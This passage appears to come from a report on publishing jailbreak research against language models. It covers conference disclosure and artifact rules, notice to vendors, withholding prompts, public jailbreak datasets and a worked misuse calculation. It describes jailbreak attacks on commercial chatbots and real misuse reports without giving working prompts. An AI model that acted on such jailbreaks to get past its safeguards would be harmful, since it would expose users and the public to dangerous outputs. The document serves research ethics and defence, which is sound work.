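Opponents objected most to enforcement. A programme chair said of the mandate that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections without review. Another senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse the same password. Some evidence supported this worry. Two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers, and some interviewees had language models write the ethics section.

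Six interviewees said that some work, such as certain research on cryptography, did not need an in-depth discussion of ethics. Two doubted that the benefits justified the effort, since few submissions had ever raised serious concerns. Half of all interviewees complained that the guidelines change every year, and USENIX has since changed its guidelines again.

The sample is small, and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, so these counts do not measure opinion in the field. Hantke and colleagues favour a mandatory section with clearly defined exceptions. To claim an exception, authors would answer USENIX's four questions as a checklist and certify that they had nothing to discuss.

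Whether a conference requires an ethics section probably matters less for attacks on deployed models than for other papers, because someone who has jailbroken a commercial chatbot knows that the result could cause harm, and reviewers are likely to ask about it. A firm disclosure deadline protects users more directly than a written ethics discussion does. The IEEE symposium has such a deadline but requires little writing. For 2026, it accepted an ethics section containing only the word "None" if there was nothing to report.

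Mandatory disclosure has critics as well. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees wanted exceptions for vendors that had broken an embargo before, or for hardware makers with long development cycles. Koch and colleagues worry about its effect on reviewing, citing research showing that some reviewers treat the CVE identifiers of reported flaws as a sign of important work. This could lead authors to pursue flaws that are easy to report. Such reviewers would also put jailbreak papers at a disadvantage, because jailbreaks seldom receive CVE identifiers.

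### Releasing code and prompts

USENIX has made its artifact requirements stricter. It introduced an open science policy in 2025, and since 2026 it has expected authors to share their artifacts with reviewers when they submit. Public release is a condition of acceptance, and a separate committee checks that the files are available before the paper appears.

Taken literally, this requirement would force a team to publish every working jailbreak behind its results, so USENIX makes exceptions. In 2026, authors could withhold artifacts "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". The 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" as an acceptable reason for withholding them.

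The older wording implies that the reason for withholding prompts expires once the vendor has deployed a defence. That works for a hosted model if the vendor has blocked the jailbreak. It is less clear that it works for an open-weight model, because a defence may never reach the copies people already have. The newer wording lets authors withhold prompts for as long as the risk lasts, but a careless team could use it to avoid scrutiny.

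Reviewers decide whether a reason for withholding material is good enough. Under USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts, if reviewers rejected the reason, authors had to release the material or the paper would not be published. The call gives zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the vendor has not yet fixed, as an example of material authors might justifiably withhold, but they still had to release everything else. A jailbreak team could therefore keep its prompts private but would have to publish the code that ran the tests and calculated the success rates.

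For sensitive files, USENIX recommended the restricted-access feature of archives such as Zenodo. The files stay permanently available, and the authors approve each request to see them. This is much easier for a small team than gated access under the NeurIPS rules, but it also lets the authors decide who can check their work.

The other conferences are more flexible. ACM CCS expects authors to share artifacts where they can, but it accepts disclosure concerns as a reason not to and encourages partial, synthetic or redacted versions. For example, a team could replace the most dangerous part of each prompt with a placeholder, so reviewers see the method without receiving a working attack. NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly encourage sharing artifacts for accepted papers but do not require it.

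USENIX prefers that reviewers see even material that will stay private, and it requires them to keep it confidential. A researcher whose NDA prevents sharing this material can say so in the paper. This would not help a bounty participant whose NDA forbids publishing the paper.

In January 2026, ACM CCS announced that outsiders had exploited a flaw in HotCRP to download about 500 papers and attachments submitted for that year's conference. The attackers did not obtain authors' names or reviews. But a paper about an unreported attack could have given them everything they needed to carry it out, especially since CCS requires papers to include the link to their online artifacts. Because a submission may leak despite confidentiality rules, authors have another reason to notify the vendor before submitting and to leave out the most harmful model answers.

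### Anonymous review and embargoes

All four conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. Contacting a vendor does not break this rule, even though the vendor's staff will then know who found the flaw. USENIX and the IEEE symposium explicitly allow such contact during review.

USENIX allows public warnings during review but asks authors not to seem to be trying to reveal their identities to reviewers. The IEEE symposium and NDSS ask authors not to advertise their results widely, but a team may need to warn as many people as possible if attackers begin using a flaw before the decision. The IEEE symposium lets authors ask the chairs for an exception in special circumstances, and NDSS tells authors with concerns to contact its chairs.

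Evidence of disclosure can reveal who the authors are. The IEEE symposium forbids full CVE identifiers in submissions because a reviewer could look one up and find the discoverer's name. Emails from vendors can also identify authors, but authors can give the dates and quote the replies without including names.

USENIX can embargo an accepted paper until the symposium opens in August, which gives the vendor more time, provided that the authors do not post a preprint. For first-cycle papers at the 2027 conference, authors must request an embargo by 11 February, but it would be safer to ask when sending the final version in January, since USENIX might otherwise publish the paper first. Second-cycle papers appear on the symposium's opening day anyway. The IEEE symposium publishes accepted papers as soon as it receives the final versions.

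### A reviewer who works for the vendor

In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) examine the dilemma of a reviewer who finds undisclosed information about their own company's product in a submission. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The team of two security researchers and a philosopher designed its cases so that two well-known approaches to ethics can lead to different answers.

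Suppose a reviewer who works for company B is assigned a paper containing a working, unreported jailbreak of B's model. A consequentialist would decide whether to tell B by weighing the likely results. Telling B could protect people for months before the paper appears, especially if B can block the attack quickly and criminals are likely to find it too. But authors who learn that reviewers pass findings to their employers may stop submitting such papers or leave out details that reviewers need. For a severe jailbreak that B could easily block, the benefits of telling B probably outweigh these risks.

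Deontologists start from duties and rights, so for them a good outcome does not automatically justify breaking the reviewer's promise of confidentiality. But the people the jailbreak endangers may have rights too, so two deontologists could disagree about which duty comes first.

Kohno and colleagues want committee members to recognise when they are arguing from different starting points, and do not favour one approach over the other. The security researchers in the group had seen such disagreements several times but had lacked the words to describe them.

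The reviewer can often avoid the choice by going to the programme chairs, who can ask the authors to notify B immediately. The authors have a strong incentive to agree, because the chairs can reject the paper. If the authors refuse and the chairs reject the paper, B still doesn't know about the flaw, and the chairs face the same choice the reviewer did.

A vendor's employee could easily end up reviewing a paper that attacks the vendor's own language model. USENIX's 2026 programme committee included employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX. As at NeurIPS, the conflict-of-interest rules do not automatically exclude them, and USENIX prohibits authors from declaring a conflict just because a reviewer is an adversary. A team worried that a vendor's employee will judge its paper unfairly can tell the chairs, but they may not exclude that person.

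### The example paper at USENIX

Suppose the example team confirms its jailbreak on 1 December 2026 and decides to submit to the second cycle of USENIX Security 2027. If it notifies companies A, B and C the same day, its schedule looks like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Team notifies A, B and C |
| 26 January 2027 | Team submits the paper, 56 days later |
| 29 January | Last day to upload artifacts for reviewers |
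| 1 March | 90-day period ends |
| 8–15 April | Team replies to reviewers |
| 6 May | USENIX announces decisions |
| 11 August | USENIX publishes the paper |

The team should write an ethics appendix even though USENIX no longer requires one. The appendix can include the disclosure record that ACL would require, and the team can update that record in April, once the 90 days are over.

The team must decide what to include in the artifacts earlier, because it cannot change them after 29 January. It could give reviewers the test code, the prompts and the scores for each attempt, but leave out the models' full answers. It would have to state in the paper which files will stay private and why. Prompts that still work on C's model are a clear case of adversarial risk. The team would have a weaker reason to withhold prompts that all three companies have blocked, and reviewers could reasonably insist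 that it release them.

The same preparation would satisfy the other three conferences. The IEEE symposium would expect the team to notify the vendors by the rebuttal deadline, which it could easily do, and NDSS would accept the disclosure record as it stands. At CCS, the team would also need to explain why its prompts work, since a 60% success rate on three companies' models is good evidence that an attack generalises but does not by itself make the study systematic.

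If C's model is still vulnerable in August, the team can deposit the remaining prompts in a restricted archive. The team will then have to decide whose access requests to approve, and C's engineers should be among the first approved.

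## What attack papers report, release and withhold

Many papers about attacks on language models do not mention any warning to the vendor. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found none that declared coordinated disclosure. Forty-one had no discussion of ethics, and 36% had no usable public code.

### What the 80-paper count measures

Lent and colleagues took their sample from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of ACL's conferences and journals. They searched for "security" together with terms for particular attacks, such as "adversarial", "backdoor" (a hidden trigger planted in a model) and "inversion" (reconstructing private text from a model's internal data), then selected the relevant papers by hand. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They estimate that the sample covers at least 35% of the security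 papers at the main ACL venues.

For each paper, they read the sections where authors would normally mention a disclosure, then searched the text for words such as "contact" and "company". A team that emailed a vendor but didn't mention it in the paper would therefore count as not having disclosed.

Many of the researchers also had nobody obvious to notify. Some attacked small models they had trained themselves, while others used BERT and RoBERTa, older models that Google and Meta released for anyone to download. Lent and colleagues still consider attacks on BERT and RoBERTa candidates for disclosure, because both models are still heavily used. It is harder to excuse the researchers who attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, and also did not state whether they had told the company.

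The count does not reliably represent jailbreak papers because the search terms did not include "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", and the sample mixes attacks with defences. Every paper in the sample also predates ACL's 30-day rule.

Security researchers seem to report disclosure more often. The extended version of *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, reports that 257 of 1,154 security papers from 2024 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Both samples include papers that found no flaw in anyone's product, so neither figure measures the share of authors who met a duty to disclose.

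Nobody seems to have published a similar count for jailbreak papers alone. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, updated 2026) comes nearest. It covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that break into computer systems. In nine of them, the researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards so that the agent would do its work, and none of the nine mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. Three other papers described warning providers about dangerous abilities. The only paper to report a new conventional vulnerability also described disclosing it to the vendor.

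Happe and Cito conclude that researchers do not think to report a bypass because they treat it as a by-product of building the agent. This explanation is plausible, though nine papers are too few to prove it. Someone who sets out to test a company's safeguards is more likely to see the result as a finding about that company.

### Obstacles to telling the vendor

Lent and colleagues attribute part of the problem to practical difficulties, such as weaknesses that a vendor may be unable to remove without retraining the model, which can be prohibitively expensive. Their example is LAION-5B, a public dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but each company that had trained a model on it still had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk. The warning was useful because it let the companies make an informed choice.

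The cost of retraining matters less for jailbreaks of hosted models, because vendors have sometimes blocked a reported technique within weeks by adding a filter.

When an open-weight model has no active maintainer, Lent and colleagues suggest posting a notice on the site that hosts the model or emailing the people who wrote the paper that introduced it.

Disclosure is also hard to do at scale, because language researchers are rewarded for experimenting on many models and each disclosure takes personal correspondence. This workload is a good reason to ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help, but it doesn't justify telling nobody.

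Lent and colleagues advise authors to contact vendors 60 to 90 days before any publication and to state in the paper that they did so. They also want authors to release demonstration code where appropriate, and count missing code as a failing, because attackers will find time to rebuild an attack from its description and busy defenders may not. The two recommendations are compatible as long as authors tell the vendor about the attack before they release the code.

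### The parts of an attack paper

Authors do not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. An attack paper contains several kinds of information, and authors can decide separately about each one:

| Part | In the example paper |
|---|---|
| Finding | One family of prompts gets prohibited answers from commercial chat models |
| Affected products | The names and versions of the models at companies A, B and C |
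| Success rates | 60% overall, or separate figures for each company and subject |
| Method | How the team builds the prompts and why they work |
| Code | The programs that write the prompts, send them and score the answers |
| Working prompts | The exact wording that succeeded |
| Harmful outputs | The models' prohibited answers |

Authors can withhold even the names of affected products. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) keeps the list matching each model to its provider in a restricted archive, along with the full transcripts. Its author contacted the affected providers, and only they and, in confidence, peer reviewers can see the archive. They can also receive a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets them check later that nobody has altered the archive. A drawback is that customers cannot tell whether they are using one of the vulnerable products.

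Several papers from 2026 release code but withhold prompts. *JailBound*, for example, releases its code and overall results but withholds the generated prompts, the attack records and the trained models. Anyone repeating the work would probably have to train replacement models, which makes misuse slower but not impossible.

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) presents an automated jailbreaking system. It reports overall success rates but omits the successful prompts, the harmful answers and the specific harmful goals the system pursued.

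*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) includes its code as supplementary material. To limit misuse, the authors packaged the code to reproduce the study's results rather than as "a turnkey attack tool". That may deter casual users, but skilled ones could presumably adapt it.

Withholding code also protects less than it once did. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into programs that can run the attacks. Its authors want to make results easier to compare, but acknowledge that the system could also make misuse easier. If a paper explains its method precisely, others may therefore be able to recreate the code and prompts its authors withheld.

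Researchers who want to check a published result may first have to repair the released code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) assessed the public files behind tests of language model safety. For jailbreak benchmarks, 75% of papers made their data available and 67% provided runnable code, but only 33% had code that worked without changes. One widely cited jailbreak repository also contained hundreds of successful and very harmful answers, which are ready to use.

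In Happe and Cito's sample, papers that released source code or offensive prompts were more likely to acknowledge that others could misuse the work. Twenty-one papers came with public source code and another six printed offensive prompts. Of these 27 papers, 70% acknowledged the potential for misuse, compared with 44% of the rest. Only four papers in the sample gave security as the reason for withholding code or restricting access to it. Overall, 57% recognised the potential for misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it.

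### How MLCommons decided what to withhold

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of decisions about what to report, release and withhold. The team, from an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

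Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each model, but gave results for each type of harm and each type of attack only as averages across all eight models. They described how they scored the answers and reported how often their automated judge made mistakes. They withheld the rewritten prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. They also withheld each model's results for particular types of harm, which an attacker could use to find the weakest model for a given purpose.

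Nobody can take back published results, so the team judged each release by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They asked how severe and widespread that harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether a lack of information was holding attackers back.

Plans for publishing results for individual models differ even between two of the most serious subjects. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish them for weapons that kill indiscriminately, because the worst outcome is catastrophic and the need for specialised knowledge is a major obstacle. For content that sexually exploits children, child-safety experts advised that such results would help organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

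Researchers also withhold some information for reasons unrelated to attackers. A developer that knows the test prompts can train its model to refuse them without making it safer in general. Maple and colleagues also thought that results for individual models on such sensitive subjects needed reliable margins of error, which they could not yet calculate because they had only 24 original requests for each type of harm and the judge's error rate was still too high.

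MLCommons reserves the complete evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. One of its member organisations has already reviewed the attack code, but a review by a group with no connection to the consortium would give outsiders more reason to trust results they cannot reproduce.

### Whom the authors told, and when

Researchers have told vendors about attacks on language models since at least 2020. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) recovered memorised text from OpenAI's GPT-2, including one person's full name, address and phone number, and the researchers disclosed their findings to the company. Anyone could already download GPT-2, so OpenAI could not have repaired the existing copies.

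Four later papers became early precedents for attacks on commercial models:

- Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, compared 30 jailbreak methods on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.
- Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 examples of ChatGPT's training data for $200.
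- Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted some of the secret parameters of commercial models.

The table compares them with three papers from 2026: the book-extraction study, *ADVERSA*, and *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026).

| Paper | Vendors notified | Notice before publication | Release | Vendor response reported |
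|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | OpenAI and Anthropic | Before submission, no dates given | Method in general terms, without prompts for the strongest attacks | Both acknowledged the work |
| Zou and colleagues | Companies hosting the closed models tested | Some, no dates given | Full | None |
| Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI, plus the developers of the other models studied | 90 days for OpenAI | Method and results after the 90 days | None |
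| Carlini and colleagues | All affected or possibly affected companies | Until defences were in place | Method and results after the repairs | Defences in place before publication |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI | At least 90 days | Full procedure | Three acknowledgements; Anthropic dropped the affected models from its app |
| *Automated jailbreak attack* | Model providers | Disclosure still under way at submission | Includes prompt templates | Still under way |
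| *ADVERSA* | None | None | General strategies and results, with prompts on request | Not applicable |

The first two papers both appeared in July 2023 and took opposite approaches to publishing prompts. Wei and colleagues withheld the exact wording of their strongest attacks to make misuse harder while the vendors worked on the problem. They demonstrated simpler attacks with a mild request about vandalism and published the success rate of every method. Their paper therefore reports that the strongest attack got prohibited answers from GPT-4 to 94% of one set of requests, but it omits the prompt used.

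Zou and colleagues disclosed their work in full, arguing that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already been published, and that any determined team would eventually find them. They expected vendors to block the examples in the paper but doubted that anyone knew how to fix the underlying weakness. They considered the added harm small "for the time being" but expected the risks to grow as models began to act on their own. Their reasoning applied to the models of 2023, and an author who uses it now would have to show that it still holds.

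Of the four teams, only Nasr and colleagues give exact dates in their disclosure statement. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August, 50 days later. In early August, other people had independently found and posted the same trick without realising that the text ChatGPT produced was training data. The 90-day embargo therefore withheld the trick's significance, although the trick itself was already public. In the statement, the researchers say they believed it had become safe to publish, but they do not describe any repair by OpenAI.

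Two researchers at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, led that study. OpenAI still got the standard 90-day disclosure period, so commercial rivalry need not prevent a normal disclosure.

Carlini and colleagues reported the most complete response from vendors. They worked with every affected company until defences were in place. They also sent advance copies of the paper to companies that might be affected, even where they could not confirm the attack. They thought attackers could have found the vulnerability too, and another team's discovery of it at about the same time supports this view.

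Parameter theft harms the vendor itself, so the vendor unsurprisingly fixed the flaw before publication. A vendor has less reason to rush a fix for a jailbreak unless outsiders apply pressure.

The June 2026 preprint *Automated jailbreak attack* describes disclosure as ongoing and provides a database of attack features and prompt templates. The stated reason is that defenders need this material to understand what gets past current filters. But if the templates become public before vendors finish their repairs, notifying the vendors privately will have done little to protect users.

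*ADVERSA* is more cautious about releasing material. The public version omits the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the harmful tasks, though verified safety researchers can request summaries of those descriptions. These details were considered too dangerous to publish, but no vendor was notified, so the companies best placed to block the attacks had to find out about them for themselves.

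Other papers justify publication without mentioning disclosure to vendors. *Moral Combat* (2026) defends explaining how a jailbreak works by arguing that openness raises awareness and motivates developers to build better safeguards. Its ethics section does not mention a private report to any developer. Such a report would also serve that purpose, and it would reach the people who can fix the vulnerability.

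*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) includes an ethics statement written to fit USENIX's 2026 policy. The statement lists five groups that the work could affect, from model developers to the researchers who read disturbing outputs. It also says it would be better to restrict further release if new evidence suggested that publication did more harm than good. This is sensible for material not yet published, but it cannot remove copies that readers have already downloaded.

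### Public collections of prompts

Withholding a prompt matters less if similar prompts are easy to download. Many are, and hobbyists wrote a large share of the early ones. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), researchers gathered prompts from online communities, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets, and found 1,405 that users had identified as jailbreaks, created by at least 803 user accounts. Visitors to one of the websites voted on how well each jailbreak worked.

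Researchers have since built much larger collections. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) provides 114,000 jailbreaks, made by applying 912 strategies to 125 harmful requests. Its authors argue that earlier collections were hard to use for reproducible research because they did not record how each prompt came about. The new collection's labels could help both defenders and attackers find the techniques a filter misses.

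JailbreakDB is larger still, with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and more than a million harmless prompts for comparison. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper). They also released a separate dataset of 166,200 records of how models responded to harmful requests under different attacks and defences.

The size of JailbreakDB is a poor measure of how many jailbreaks still work. Four of the sources supply 81% of the prompts, and some entries are harmful requests with no jailbreak technique. Many others come from studies of older models. Hong and colleagues used 20 attacks and 100 harmful requests in their experiments, so they did not test the whole collection against current commercial products.

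Hong and colleagues argue that the release is justified because it lets researchers compare attacks on equal terms, developers test defences, and outsiders check misleading claims about safety. They acknowledge that the material could make safeguards easier to bypass, and ask users to respect providers' policies. JailbreakDB itself collects prompts that were already public from 48 sources, though a single download makes them easier to obtain.

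Hong and colleagues paraphrase harmful requests and answers in their paper to avoid reproducing dangerous content directly. But the accompanying dataset contains the models' original outputs, so the paraphrasing protects only people who read the paper without opening the dataset.

Their list of sources also includes 1,898 prompts labeled "Jailbroken", apparently after Wei and colleagues' paper. These may not be the prompts that Wei and colleagues withheld, since other researchers may have rebuilt the attacks from the published description. Either way, withholding the prompts in 2023 did not keep prompts of that kind out of public collections.

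Datasets that contain only harmful requests pose less risk than jailbreaks, because a model would normally refuse the requests, while a jailbreak makes it answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) includes such a dataset and justifies its release on the grounds that the requests were either already public or similar to material a layperson could find online in under an hour. It also describes the use of jailbreaks in terrorism as still hypothetical. The reports about Boko Haram have since undermined the second reason, but the first still holds for simple requests.

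*JailbreakBench* (2024) is among the most open collections. It releases all of its code and data under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. According to Maple and colleagues, it also requires researchers who submit results to make their attack material public. This makes results easy to check, but Maple and colleagues warn that open benchmarks lose value as developers train on them.

Other researchers ask for something in return for access:

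- *JailbreakQR* (2025), a set of 400 jailbreak prompts with the models' responses, requires an institutional email address or an ORCID (a researcher identification number), along with a signed data use agreement.
- *GuidedBench*, with 200 test cases, asks users to explain briefly how they plan to use it.
- *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, which accompanies an ACL 2026 paper on defences, requires users to share their contact details and accept conditions.

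These checks vary in strength. An institutional address is some evidence that a person works where they claim to, but anyone can register for an ORCID, and a stated purpose is easy to invent. Even a weak check leaves a record of who asked for the data, which might discourage some people. None of these checks can stop an approved user from passing the files on.

### What the example team could publish

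If the example team follows Wei and colleagues, it will name the three companies' models, report the 60% success rate and explain in general terms why the prompts work. It will withhold the prompts' exact wording and the models' harmful answers. If it follows Zou and colleagues, it will notify the companies and then publish the prompts too, including those that still work on company C's model.

In either case, the team should write a disclosure statement with more detail than most of these papers provide. A few sentences are enough to summarise its disclosure record for the three companies and list which parts of the work it is withholding, why, and who may ask to see them.

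The team must also check that what it publishes does not reveal what it withholds. Its code may contain the prompts as examples or generate them automatically. Separate success rates for each company would show which model is easiest to attack. If the paper describes the family of prompts precisely enough for a system like Jailbreak Foundry to rebuild it, withholding the wording will not protect against misuse of C's model for long.

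## Arguments over which details to publish

Researchers still disagree about whether to publish everything, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023, or to withhold the strongest prompts, as Wei and colleagues did. Few object to a paper that reports an attack and its success rate. Most of the argument is about publishing working prompts and the code that generates them.

### Reasons to release everything

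Full release lets other people reproduce a result, which is one reason Hong and colleagues gave for publishing their prompts and the models' answers. Without them, a success rate is hard to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the answers it counts were dangerous or useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of existing attacks on three small open-weight models, warns that a high score from an automated grader is not evidence of real harm and that a low score does not guarantee safety.

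A few qualified people could check the work privately, as conference reviewers do, which is enough to catch a false claim in one paper. But private review doesn't help a researcher who wants to test a new defence against the same attack two years later, unless the authors still answer requests for the files.

Defenders also need real attacks to train and test against. In its chapter on the JailbreakBench collection, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls training on jailbreak prompts a promising way to make models more robust. But the JailbreakBench team had already shared its prompts and results with leading AI companies, so those companies did not need the public release. The release was more useful to academics, smaller developers and firms that host open-weight models, since few authors would think to notify them. Their need is a good reason to give them access,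 but a weaker reason to release the attacks to everyone.

Publicity can also make a vendor act. The patch-speed studies suggest that it makes software companies release fixes sooner, and an AI company that has ignored a private report may respond to a public one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They think researchers do this when vendors make legal threats or break promises, and they want better reporting channels so that researchers don't resort to it.

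However, the pressure comes mostly from the news that an attack exists and that the company did nothing. A team can report both without printing a prompt. The company might then deny that the attack works, as Anthropic did when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. In that case, the team could let an independent expert run the prompts and confirm the result.

In attack papers, the most common argument for publishing details seems to be that attackers already know the methods. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), which presents an automated jailbreaking tool, defends "transparency and full disclosure" partly by arguing that its methods are simple and well documented, so a determined attacker could develop similar ones. The JailbreakBench chapter adds that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is already open source.

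Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that an author who defends publication by pointing to similar work, already in print or soon to be, is considering only the effect of one more paper. They want each author to ask what decision the whole field should make. Otherwise every team can excuse its own release by citing the previous one, and nobody is responsible for the result.

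Some papers that argue for openness still restrict what they release. *TurboFuzzLLM* limits access to its jailbreak templates to verified researchers. *The Trojan Example* (2025) argues that keeping vulnerabilities obscure favours adversaries, who probably use similar tactics already, but its authors planned to remove the harmful material from their public code and give reviewers the complete version.

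### Reasons to hold material back

Anyone who can paste text into a chat window can use a working prompt, so *ADVERSA* withholds exact wordings, on the grounds that they would help misusers "without commensurate research benefit". Supporters of release can answer that unskilled people can already download hundreds of thousands of prompts. But many of those are old, and vendors have had time to block them. A prompt from a new paper may still work on the day it appears, which would make it far more useful to misusers than another old one.

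A second worry is that the vendor's fix may not last. Filters can block a reported technique within weeks, but variations sometimes get through, and a published prompt gives attackers a starting point for finding them. An advocate of full disclosure would say that secrecy only hides the weak defence, and that outsiders need the prompts to test the fix. The point about testing is fair, although a vendor or an independent laboratory could run the tests without releasing anything.

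The objection is hardest to answer when a single success could kill many people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who otherwise want much more openness, think it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the vendor responds. A later fix would not take that information back. Someone with instructions from a jailbroken model would still need materials, equipment and skill, and most people who tried would fail. That makes a disaster less likely, but it gives outsiders no reason to want the prompt, since they can learn that the model's protection failed from a report that omits it.

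### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but delayed releasing the largest versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month.

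Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were relying too much on comparisons with software security. They argued that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field, and they set out the factors to consider.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, who could write the code themselves, while finished code helps people who could not. By the same logic, a working jailbreak prompt extends the zone to people with almost no skill.

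Defenders may also already know about the attack, in which case a warning is redundant. If they don't, the warning's value depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

The case for publishing details is strong for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers can also find many flaws without help, so secrecy gains little. The case is much weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such a finding was normal.

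Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI would often resemble the locks. Their example is a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring ordinary calls. Large technology companies would have to build many of the defences, but they are also among the most likely to discover an AI technique themselves, so they learn less from a publication than attackers do.

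They tentatively concluded that publication would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and better oversight of laboratories, which could still justify publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument predates ChatGPT and concerns the publication of AI research in general, so it only partly fits jailbreaks. Two groups might defend against a jailbreak. People who might receive a fraudulent call or email are in the position Shevlane and Dafoe describe, but the vendor of a hosted model is more like a software company, because its filter can protect everyone at once. Publishing a jailbreak is therefore closer to publishing a software flaw if the vendor has a working fix, and otherwise closer to publishing the master-key method.

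### What reported misuse suggests

Shevlane and Dafoe had few real cases to work with in 2020, but there are more now. According to the reports that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, the aims of Boko Haram's jailbreak training include repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

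When a group runs training sessions, its members teach each other what they know, so secrecy about techniques already in circulation does little to stop them. But sharing also increases the damage from a new technique, since one member who reads a paper can teach the rest. People who have to be taught jailbreaking can probably follow a method but not invent one.

The evidence on whether attackers already have working jailbreaks differs by model. Combinations of simple, public techniques produced the universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, but only for two of the four models tested. Publishing one more prompt adds little for those two, but it could matter a great deal for models on which the simple techniques fail, because working prompts for them are scarce. An author who says that attackers have plenty of jailbreaks should therefore be able to name some that work on the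 model in question.

These cases do not show how much research papers contribute to misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not trace either group's jailbreaks to a publication. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* mentions Anthropic's warning about cybercrime, but that warning concerns the use of AI in general. The people misusing the models might have copied prompts from a paper, found them on a forum or written their own.

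AI companies could help settle this argument because they can see what people type into their models. If a company compared the prompts in accounts it bans with those in published papers, it could estimate how often attackers copy from researchers and how soon after publication they start doing so. Such a study would be much better evidence than either side has now.

### A worked example with invented numbers

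A simple sum can show how much the decision depends on the vendor's fix. Suppose five people already know of a jailbreak and misuse it, and that publishing the prompts raises the number to 200. Count one person misusing it for one month as one misuser-month, and add these up over a year:

| Decision and outcome | Calculation | Misuser-months |
|---|---|---|
| The finder tells nobody | 5 × 12 | 60 |
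| The finder publishes at once, and the vendor fixes the model in half a month | 200 × 0.5 | 100 |
| The finder gives three months' notice, then publishes, and the fix lasts | 5 × 3 | 15 |
| The finder gives three months' notice, then publishes, but no fix lasts | 5 × 3 + 200 × 9 | 1,815 |

The researchers do the same thing in the last two rows of the table, but one row has the best result and the other has the worst, depending on whether the fix lasts.

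The researchers have to decide before they know which of these rows applies. If p is the probability that the fix lasts, the expected total after three months' notice is 15 + 1,800 × (1 − p), which is lower than the 60 for secrecy only if p is above 97.5%. Even if the published prompts work for only a week before the vendor blocks them again, they add about 50 misuser-months, which raises the total above the 60 for secrecy.

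Immediate release looks tolerable in the table only because the vendor fixes the model quickly and the fix holds. Without a lasting fix, 200 people misuse the jailbreak each month, for a total of 2,400 over the year.

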